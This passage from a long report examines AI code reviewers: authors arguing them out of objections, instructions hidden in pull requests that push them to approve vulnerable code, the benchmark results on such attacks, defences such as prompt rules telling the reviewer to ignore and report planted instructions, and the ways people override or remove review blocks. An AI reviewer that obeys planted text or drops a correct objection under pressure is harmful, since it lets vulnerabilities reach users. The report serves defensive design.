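Instructions alone may not be reliable. Liu and Gao's best instruction seemed to work at first but failed on new data. It worked better to add a separate call to the model that checked each claim against the code and flagged the failed claims for the auditing model. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points for one model, but the gain for a second model was smaller and not statistically significant.

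In the search box dispute, the author might claim that another function removes dangerous characters from the visitor's text. A separate agent would look for that function and report that it doesn't exist or the search box never calls it, and the block would stay. For the `_mean` objection, the agent would find the check in `daily_report`, and the test with an empty list would pass. When a suitable test exists, its result should count for more than anyone's argument, as it did in Agarwal's OpenSSL case.

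An evidence rule works badly when the dispute is about intentions. If the author says an alert is supposed to stay on screen, no test can confirm that this was the intention. The reviewer could accept a written requirement as evidence, but many teams won't have one, and an author could add one to the change itself, so somebody responsible for the product has to decide.

### A fresh reviewer or a person

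Kim and Khashabi's results also support giving the dispute to a fresh reviewer. When they showed a model the two competing answers side by side and asked which was better, it abandoned about 31 percent of its right answers on average, compared with 45 percent when the same reasoning came as a user's reply. It also corrected fewer of its wrong answers, about 56 percent instead of 66. At these rates, a fresh reviewer would keep about ten more of the right objections among the 100 and leave about three more wrong ones standing. That is worthwhile if a missed defect costs $2,000 and a false block costs $150.

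The improvement isn't guaranteed, since GPT-4o mini gave up more correct answers as a judge than in conversation. Copies of one model tend to share misconceptions, so it makes sense to use a different model where possible. It also makes sense to hide which of the two arguments came from the author.

Human judgment takes the most resources, but not every dispute needs it. If the AI reviewer keeps its objection, the author can fix the code or ask for an override. Withdrawing an objection is more dangerous, because the block disappears without anyone but the author noticing. A team could therefore require someone other than the author to confirm each withdrawal of a blocking finding.

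The selective reviewer withdrew 45 objections. If a colleague spends half an hour checking each at $100 an hour, the checks cost $2,250. Suppose the colleague reinstates 14 of the 21 correct objections and authors fix nine in ten of those. The team gains about 12.6 fixes, so the checks pay for themselves if a defect costs more than about $180, or about $235 if each reinstated block also causes $50 of delay. This assumes that the colleague reinstates no wrong objections and reads the code. The one-line approvals in Zhong and colleagues' study suggest that the colleague may not read it.

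For most teams, a combination would probably work best. The AI reviewer can settle disputes about ordinary comments by itself, since little depends on them. It can also lift a block by itself when a new version of the code fixes the defect or a test on the real code path shows that the defect never existed. If the author offers only an argument, a separate agent should check it against the code, and a person should confirm any decision to lift the block before the change merges.

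## Instructions to the reviewer hidden in the change

An author can try to prevent an AI reviewer from objecting by writing text into the change for the reviewer to read, rather than openly disputing the objection afterward. The text may order the reviewer to approve the change or give a false account of why the code is safe.

### Why the problem is built in

A reviewer has to read what the author wrote to do its job. The description gives the purpose of the change, a reply may contain the evidence needed to lift a mistaken block, and the repository's instruction files can describe dependencies that aren't visible in the diff. Microsoft (2026) describes a pattern common to AI review tools from different vendors, in which the system puts text from the pull request into the model's prompt and then acts on the model's output. Some of that text comes from people the repository's owner has no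 reason to trust.

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. The developer of the weather dashboard can write the search box so that the database searches for a visitor's text and never runs it as a command. Language models have no such barrier. As *GitInject* (2026) explains, the owner's instructions and the author's description both reach the model as text in the same context window, which holds everything the model reads. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, which makes a model less likely to follow instructions in the author's description but doesn't rule it out.

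Instruction files are the hardest case because the reviewer is supposed to follow them. *GitInject* warns that if the automated job loads these files from the author's branch, the agent treats the author's version as if it came from the owner.

A filter can't simply delete everything persuasive, since an honest author also explains why a change is safe.

### How well current reviewers resist

Fixed, general-purpose text has little effect on most models. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, gave eight models 100 short vulnerable programs, with and without comments written to mislead them. Detection rates rose or fell by at most five percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. With the comments, the five commercial models missed 14 vulnerabilities they had caught without them and caught 13 they had missed, which looks like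 random variation.

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts, found on its hosting platform by the company's security team in March, that contained text aimed at AI auditors. The team then added similar text to 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and tested seven models on them. In the main comparison, the three flagship models detected as many scripts as before or slightly more, although the average for all seven fell under some conditions. One cheaper model's detection rate dropped from 90 to 67 percent. Without the added text it had been the most accurate of the seven, so a team choosing a reviewer on that accuracy alone would have picked the model that was easiest to mislead.

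Text written for a particular change is more dangerous than generic text. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tested two deployed reviewers, Claude Code and CodeRabbit. Generic text gave no significant advantage, but with tailored text Claude Code approved 8 of 17 harmful changes and CodeRabbit 7 of 16. The samples are small, but most of the approvals recurred when the researchers repeated the reviews.

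The largest test, *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026), reversed real security fixes to restore old vulnerabilities and submitted each change under several misleading descriptions. It kept 1,062 pull requests that had got past at least one of two inexpensive reviewers, then tested eight reviewers on them. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected roughly 70 percent or more even under the descriptions that worked best, while weaker models rejected less than 40 percent. Of the changes GLM-5 approved under the description that misled it most, it rejected over 80 percent when the same code had a different description.

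The benchmark contains no sound changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would get a perfect score. It also has no honest descriptions for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many approvals came from the false descriptions and how many from missing the bug.

Vendors report much lower failure rates on a somewhat different problem. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8. For coding agents, Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's own June evaluation, in which an attacker that adapted to the model had a success rate of 0.41 percent against Claude Fable 5.

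These tests mainly measure whether an agent obeys orders planted in the material it is given. A reviewer can ignore every such order and still believe a false explanation, because believing explanations is part of reviewing. The ability to ignore planted orders and the ability to spot false explanations need not improve together. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) calls the model the company's most robust so far on an outside test of planted instructions, but reports that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

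A low failure rate is also less reassuring if the author can keep trying. Suppose a reviewer follows hidden instructions in 0.4 percent of attempts, independently each time. An author who made 200 attempts would have about a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Each new version of a pull request normally gets a new review, so after the reviewer catches one suspicious instruction, the team should end automatic approval for that change and send it to a person.

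### Defences and what they leave uncovered

Cloudflare's code reviewer receives its material in labelled sections, such as the description, the comments and the team's own review instructions. An author who copied those labels into a description might make part of it look like a section written by the system, so Cloudflare removes them from the author's text before the model reads it. This is easy and reliable, but it doesn't remove misleading sentences written in plain English.

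Removing code comments goes further, and Cloudflare's security team recommends it for auditing scripts. The evidence for it in code review is mixed. When Thornton tried it on four models, two improved by three or four points and two got worse, including DeepSeek, which fell from 93 to 89 percent. Comments often help a reviewer understand the code, and even without them the change's author can still put instructions in the description, in file names or in text that the program displays. When Thornton had the code reviewed both with and without comments and kept every finding, detection rose to 96.1 percent, at twice the cost. Thornton didn't measure false alarms, which this method would probably increase.

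A team can also tell the reviewer to distrust the author's text. Hugging Face does this in the prompt for its AI reviewer, serge, which is told not to follow instructions found in a pull request and to report suspicious ones as findings. In Thornton's test, a similar warning cut the vulnerabilities newly missed by the commercial models from 14 to 4, though chance may explain some of that. The warning is more text in the same context window, so it can't guarantee that the model will resist hidden instructions. Melo and colleagues suggest a more demanding procedure, in which the reviewer lists the author's claims, tests each one against the code, the tests and the project's history, and gives no weight to any it can't check.

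A stricter defence is to load the reviewer's own rules from the repository's default branch, usually main. Serge does this for its review rules, the script that gathers background information and the list of tools it may use. This stops a pull request from changing the rules for its own review, but it can still change them for later reviews once it merges. A person should therefore approve every change to these files, as Mawer argued for the files that guide coding agents.

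Limiting the reviewer's permissions reduces the damage when the other defences fail, though it doesn't make the verdict more reliable. Microsoft notes that some review agents can also modify files and create commits. An agent with those permissions could add harmful code itself, and one with access to passwords could publish them. A reviewer that can only read code and post findings can do little worse than give a bad review. Hugging Face also restricts posting, using ordinary code to drop any inline comment that points outside the diff.

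The strongest protection comes from checks that don't interpret prose. A test that sends a hostile search through the weather dashboard will fail if the text reaches the database as a command, whatever the change's description claims. A scanner that looks for passwords in the code is also unaffected by the description. Thornton got the best detection rate, 96.9 percent, by giving the models a static analysis tool's warnings to verify. That rate somewhat overstates the method's effectiveness, since static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the test set. The merge rules should also use each tool's result directly, because a reviewer that has accepted a false explanation might dismiss a correct warning.

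Such checks find only what somebody thought to test for, and a missing permission check may not break any test. An author can also weaken a test in the same pull request that needs it. The team should therefore take the configuration of its required checks from the merged branch and ask a person to approve any change that removes or relaxes a test.

### The power to object and the power to approve

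The harm a successful hidden instruction does depends on what the reviewer's verdict can do. Suppose outsiders submit 100 changes that each contain a planted vulnerability. Automated tests stop 20 of them. The AI reviewer normally catches 90 percent of the rest, and a colleague who reads the code carefully catches half of whatever reaches them. Suppose also that these layers fail independently.

| What a merge requires, besides passing the tests | Vulnerable changes merged, reviewer working normally | Vulnerable changes merged, reviewer misled every time |
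|---|---|---|
| No AI objection, and approval from a careful colleague | 4 | 40 |
| No AI objection, and approval from a colleague who catches only 10% | 7 | 72 |
| Approval from the AI reviewer alone | 8 | 80 |

Misleading a reviewer that can only object leaves the team with the checks it had before it installed the reviewer. But if the reviewer's approval is enough to merge a change, misleading it leaves only the tests.

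The middle row shows how a team can lose most of this protection without changing any settings. Zhong and colleagues found that people often answered an AI agent's review with one short comment. A person who approves because the AI found nothing has let the AI decide, even if the rules require human approval. Melo and colleagues warn against treating an agent's approval as evidence that anyone has properly vetted the change.

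A dishonest author wants the reviewer to approve the change and gains nothing by persuading it to block. When the author may be hostile, an approval is therefore less trustworthy than usual, while a block is about as trustworthy as it would otherwise be.

Cloudflare's in-house AI reviewer can both approve and block merge requests. Cloudflare writes that the system "isn't a replacement for human code review", but it doesn't say whether a person must also approve each merge request. If so, a colleague could still stop a harmful change after hidden instructions mislead the AI reviewer. If not, the AI reviewer's approval could be the last one the change needs. Cloudflare's employees also pose a smaller risk than strangers would.

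If an administrator lets Copilot approve changes, it can approve a change but not block one, and approving is the riskier power. In a repository that requires a single approval, Copilot's could be enough to merge a change once the other checks pass. Requiring two approvals keeps a person involved unless the second comes from another AI system. Claude Approvals lets a team decide for each folder whether a person must approve, and a folder whose rule requires no human approval belongs in the last row of the table. Codex and Anthropic's Code Review leave approval to others, so hidden instructions that mislead either one can only remove an objection.

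### Whether agents can replace human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that an agent's approval should be enough for most changes. The essay offers no new experiment. Monperrus argues that agents can serve four purposes of code review more cheaply than people: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes. People at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review. Under this proposal, people would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture and code that the law requires a named person to answer for.

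The essay's better argument is that having AI write code and people check it only looks safe. People can't keep up with the volume, and long, plausible AI-written changes are hard to check by eye, so reviewers approve whatever passes the tests. The table partly supports this. If the colleague catches only 10 percent of the vulnerabilities, removing that colleague raises the number of harmful changes that get through from 72 to 80 when the AI has been misled, and from 7 to 8 when it hasn't.

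Monperrus himself raises the objection about embedded instructions. He concedes that the attack has "no fully solved defences" and does not exist for human reviewers, and he tells organisations to treat it as a first-class threat. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also said the problem may never be fully solved. Monperrus answers some other objections with a remedy, such as requiring several independent agents to agree before a change merges, but that would help less here because all the agents would read the same misleading text.

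The concession also undermines part of his proposal. Monperrus wants people to step in when an agent is uncertain or when a change crosses an explicit risk threshold. An instruction that gets the agent to approve a change may also stop it from being uncertain, so nobody would be called. The threshold can still work if a fixed rule sets it based on which files changed and who submitted them, but not if the agent judges the risk after reading the author's description.

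Whether an agent's approval is enough therefore depends heavily on who can submit changes. Suppose a careful human review costs $50, a successful attack costs $1 million, and every attack misleads the AI. By the table's figures, the human reviewer stops 40 more of every 100 attacks. If one change in 100,000 is an attack, which might be true of a company's own staff, that protection is worth about $4 per change, and catching honest mistakes has to be worth the other $46 to justify the review. If one change in 1,000 is an attack, the protection is worth $400 per change, far more than the review costs. The protection equals the cost of the review when one change in 8,000 is an attack.

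This is awkward for open-source projects, where contributors wait weeks for a review and Monperrus expects agents to relieve the maintainers. Those projects need the help most, but they also accept changes from strangers. An AI reviewer can still save maintainers time by blocking bad contributions before anyone reads them, and a person can then approve the rest.

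## How a block is overridden

Sometimes a team has to merge a change that its AI reviewer has blocked. The reviewer may be wrong, or it may be right about a defect that matters less than getting the change out. GitHub (2023) gives the example of a developer who has to fix an outage quickly and pushes code containing a password, planning to deal with the password afterwards. An override therefore doesn't show that the reviewer was wrong.

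### Five ways past a block

| Route | Who can use it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the finding | Usually anyone with write access | A reason, attached to the finding |
| Resolve the comment thread | Usually the author or a colleague | A closed thread, often with no reason |
| Bypass the merge rules | Administrators and anyone they authorise | An audit entry, unless the user is exempt |
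| Give an emergency command | At Cloudflare, a human reviewer | The comment and a log entry |
| Remove the check | Anyone who can edit the CI file or the merge rules | An edit to the file or settings |

Dismissing a finding leaves the most useful record. In GitHub Code Quality, anyone with write access can dismiss one by giving a reason, such as that the code is only used in tests. The change can then merge, but the finding stays in the repository's backlog and appears in future pull requests, according to GitHub's *Preventing code quality issues from reaching your default branch*. The service can also block a change for low test coverage. For those blocks, GitHub tells authors to add or change tests and mentions no way to dismiss them.

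Administrators can also let chosen people or programs bypass the merge rules. Since May 2026 they have been able to name individual users instead of creating a team or role for one person (GitHub, 2026). GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) distinguishes a standard bypass, which someone must choose explicitly and which appears prominently in the audit records, from an exemption, which "silently skips enforcement". An exemption suits a bot that is moving many repositories, but it would be a poor choice for a bot that writes code, because its changes could get past a block without anyone deciding to allow them.

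Until March 2023, an administrator who bypassed a rule by pushing code directly saw no notice that they had done so. Git now lists the bypassed rules in its response to the push, according to GitHub's *Info messages for bypassing branch protections in Git* (2023).

Removing the check leaves the worst record, because every later merge looks normal and the number of overrides falls to zero. Teams at Cloudflare turn on the AI reviewer by adding a few lines to their CI file, so deleting those lines would presumably turn it off. On GitHub, an administrator would also have to remove the check from the required list, because a required check that never reports a result keeps blocking the merge.

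For serious defects, a team can require a second person to approve each override. GitHub offers this for push protection, which stops developers from uploading passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Metrics for push protection bypass requests* (2024) describes metrics for how many requests had each outcome and how long requests wait on average. A team that requires approval to override AI blocks should count that wait as part of the harm from a false block. In an emergency, it could let one person override immediately and have a colleague review the decision the next day.

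### Cloudflare's "break glass" comment

If a human reviewer comments "break glass" on a merge request, Cloudflare's system approves the change regardless of what the AI found. The system looks for the comment before the review starts, so it also works when a bug or an outage at a model provider has disabled the AI reviewer. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, engineers used it 288 times in 48,095 merge requests, or 0.6 percent. Cloudflare calls this the metric it is proudest of.

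The reviewer never blocked most of those merge requests, so the 0.6 percent isn't the share of blocks that engineers overrode. Cloudflare doesn't publish how many merge requests the reviewer blocked. The 7,425 critical findings counted earlier give a rough upper limit, although the reviewer can also block over a risk to production when no single finding is rated critical. The table assumes that all 288 uses overrode a block.

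| Merge requests blocked | Share of all merge requests | Share of blocks overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 7,425 | 15.4% | 3.9% |
| 2,405 | 5% | 12% |
| 481 | 1% | 60% |

Some of the 288 uses probably didn't override a block. An engineer might post the comment to ship an urgent fix without waiting for the review, or because the reviewer was down. But the count also leaves out anyone who cleared a finding by replying "won't fix". At 0.6 percent, the command is used rarely enough that somebody could read every case, which would take 144 hours at half an hour each. Cloudflare would learn far more from sorting the cases into false blocks, emergencies and outages than from the percentage.

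### When the reviewer itself fails

If the AI service is down, a required check can't pass, so it stops every merge without having found anything wrong. Sentry gives this as its first reason for keeping its own check optional. A gate fails closed if it stops merges during an outage, and fails open if it lets changes through unreviewed.

It can be hard to tell in advance which of these a product will do. Sentry says in one place that an outage or timeout gives the check an error status, and in another that it gives a neutral one. GitHub would block the merge on an error but treat a neutral status as a pass. Once Sentry withdraws the product, a repository that still requires the check will probably be unable to merge anything until an administrator removes the requirement.

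Whether to fail open depends on the cost of a defect. Suppose the reviewer is down for an afternoon while 50 changes wait to merge, and 2 percent of changes are faulty. Normally the reviewer catches 90 percent of faulty changes, and authors fix 90 percent of those. Failing open would let through about 0.8 defects that the reviewer would have prevented. If each delayed change costs $50, failing closed costs $2,500, so it is worthwhile only if a defect costs more than about $3,100. A longer outage favours failing open, because each change waits longer but is no more likely to be faulty.

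When the AI reviewer is down, a team could block merges to the code that sends out storm warnings (fail closed) and allow them elsewhere (fail open), then review the merged changes when the service returns. Changes from strangers should wait for the reviewer or for a person, because a dishonest author could get past a gate that fails open by making the reviewer crash, perhaps with an enormous change.

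Cloudflare tries to keep failures rare. Each specialist agent has five minutes to finish, or ten for code quality, and the whole group has 25. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older model from the same family, and staff can turn off a failing provider for every running job within five seconds. Reviews seldom reach the time limits, since 99 percent finish in under ten and a half minutes. Some apparent failures were slow reviews that engineers cancelled because they looked stuck. Cloudflare almost eliminated these cancellations by printing a message every 30 seconds to show that the model was still thinking.

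A partial failure may be harder to notice. If the security agent times out, the coordinator receives no security findings, and Cloudflare doesn't say whether the coordinator can still approve the change. If it can, the gate fails open for security defects and the check passes as usual.

### Why developers override other automated blocks

I know of no published data on why people override AI reviewers' blocks. The closest comparison is with tools that scan code for secrets, which also block code and let developers override the block. Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022) studied one at a large software company over the year to May 2020 in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*. Developers bypassed 51.4 percent of its blocks, removed the suspected secret in 26.2 percent of cases and abandoned the upload in the other 22.4 percent.

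The researchers then asked developers who had recently bypassed a block whether it had been right, and 113 answered.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| It was not a real credential | 44% |
| The code was already there before my change | 6% |
| It was real, and we will leave it in | 14% |
| It was real, and we have already removed it | 14% |
| It was real, and we intend to remove it | 8% |
| Something else | 13% |

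At least 36 percent of these developers had therefore overridden a correct block. Those who meant to leave the credential in mostly said it wasn't used in production or protected nothing important. Those who planned to remove it later mentioned deadlines, or not knowing where else to put it. Nobody checked the answers, and developers have a reason to say a block they bypassed was wrong.

The survey also left out developers who obeyed the block, so it can't show how accurate the scanner was. If half of the bypassed blocks were false, they made up about 26 percent of all blocks. The scanner's precision would then be about 74 percent if every obeyed block was correct, or 50 percent if half of the obeyed blocks were also false.

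The share of static analysis overrides that look justified depends on what counts as a false alarm. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) classifies 708 cases where Java developers had told a tool to stop showing a warning. Only 4 to 5 percent of the warnings were technically wrong. Another 61 to 68 percent were accurate but gave no good reason to change the code, for instance because the code was only a test. Blocking a change over one of these would count as a false block. The remaining 27 to 34 percent were real problems that the developers had left for later.

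Permanent overrides can also hide problems that are introduced later. *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined ten Python projects and found that 50.8 percent of the instructions to ignore a warning no longer hid anything. But 59 instructions later hid at least 184 new warnings. One of them covered a whole file and at first hid three warnings, then 56 more about a different piece of code. An override of an AI finding should therefore apply only to that finding in that version of the code, and a team should be wary of telling its reviewer to ignore a whole file.

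### What an override rate can show

A high override rate may mean that the reviewer blocks too much, or that authors don't care. A low one may mean that the blocks are accurate, or that developers give in to wrong ones because arguing takes longer. Here are four imaginary teams, each with 100 blocks:

| Team | Overridden | Of those, correct blocks | Obeyed | Of those, correct blocks | Sensible response |
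|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy reviewer | 50 | 5 | 50 | 45 | Turn the worst rules into comments |
| Careless authors | 50 | 40 | 50 | 45 | Require a second person for overrides |
| Accurate reviewer | 5 | 1 | 95 | 90 | Keep blocking |
| Compliant authors | 5 | 1 | 95 | 35 | Turn the worst rules into comments |

The first two teams have the same override rate but need opposite remedies. The careless team also benefits less from blocking, since every correct block that people override raises the threshold at which blocking is worthwhile. The last team's developers have obeyed 60 false blocks, yet on a dashboard the team looks as healthy as the third.

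Hospitals have studied this problem for longer, because their software warns doctors about risky prescriptions and doctors override most of the warnings. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), clinicians judged 200 alerts that emergency doctors had overridden and 182 that they had apparently obeyed. The clinicians found that 7 percent of the overridden alerts and 7.7 percent of the obeyed ones were right, so whether a doctor obeyed an alert was almost no guide to whether it was right.

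Doctors also overrode many of the alerts they had seemed to obey, by cancelling the prescription and then reordering it within 48 hours. Counting these, the doctors overrode 355 of the 382 alerts. Only 15 of the overridden alerts (4 percent) were correct, but there were only 28 correct alerts in all, so the doctors overrode more than half of them. A team that finds few mistaken overrides should therefore also check what share of its correct blocks people override.

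A much larger share of overrides can be mistaken when the alerts are better. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction warnings from a system that screened out many unimportant ones, and judged 68.2 percent of the overrides appropriate. The sample came from the clinicians who overrode most often, so the figure may not hold for other clinicians. These percentages won't carry over to a merge gate, because they come from hospital alerts rather than code review, and Park and colleagues' alerts did not require a response.

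### Auditing overridden and obeyed blocks

A team has to judge a sample of its blocks, including ones that authors obeyed, to find out which of the four teams it resembles. The list of overrides is easier to get. GitHub (2026) has a dashboard that shows bypasses over time and the people and repositories with the most bypasses, and a team can export the data. The team should add dismissed findings, threads closed without a code change and any edits that removed the check.

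A review of overrides shouldn't rely on the reasons developers gave. According to GitHub's *About push protection for repositories and organizations*, a developer who bypasses a block by selecting "It's a false positive" or "It's used in tests" creates an alert that is already closed, while "I'll fix it later" creates an open one. Because the developer's answer determines whether the alert is open, the closed alerts most need checking.

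A few people may account for most overrides. At Rahman and colleagues' company, 20 percent of the developers who had encountered a block made 85 percent of the bypasses, possibly because they worked on files full of credentials. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* dealt with this by sampling 200 overrides from the group that overrode alerts most often and 100 from everyone else.

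The people judging the blocks should see the finding and the code as it was when the block was issued, but not the author's name, the later edits or whether anyone overrode the block. Otherwise they may assume that a block was right because the author complied. Two people should judge each case separately against a written standard, and a third should settle disagreements. The two may still disagree often. In Park and colleagues' study, clinicians agreed only moderately on whether an alert was right, and less on whether the doctor had responded well.

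If the sample contains equal numbers of overridden and obeyed blocks, the team has to weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose authors overrode 100 of 1,000 blocks and obeyed 900, and the team judges 50 of each, finding that 10 of the overridden blocks (20 percent) and 40 of the obeyed ones (80 percent) were correct. Applying these rates to all 1,000 blocks gives 20 correct blocks among the overridden and 720 among the obeyed, so the reviewer's precision is about 74 percent. Combining the two samples without weighting would give 50 percent. With samples of 50, each group's rate could easily be off by 11 points in either direction.

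The team should also follow the merged changes for a few months, looking for reverts, outages and later bug fixes in the same lines. If overridden code fails in the way the reviewer predicted, the block was right. A few months without problems is weaker evidence that the block was wrong, because some defects take years to show up. This method doesn't work for obeyed blocks, since the original code never went live. For those, somebody has to run the original code to try to reproduce the defect, then check that the edit made to satisfy the reviewer didn't break anything.

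The team can reuse the judged cases to test changes to its reviewer. GitHub tested a new checking step for its secret scanner on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, and the step removed 75.76 percent of them, according to GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*. A team should also keep its correct blocks for such tests, because a reviewer that never blocked anything would get a perfect score on false blocks alone.
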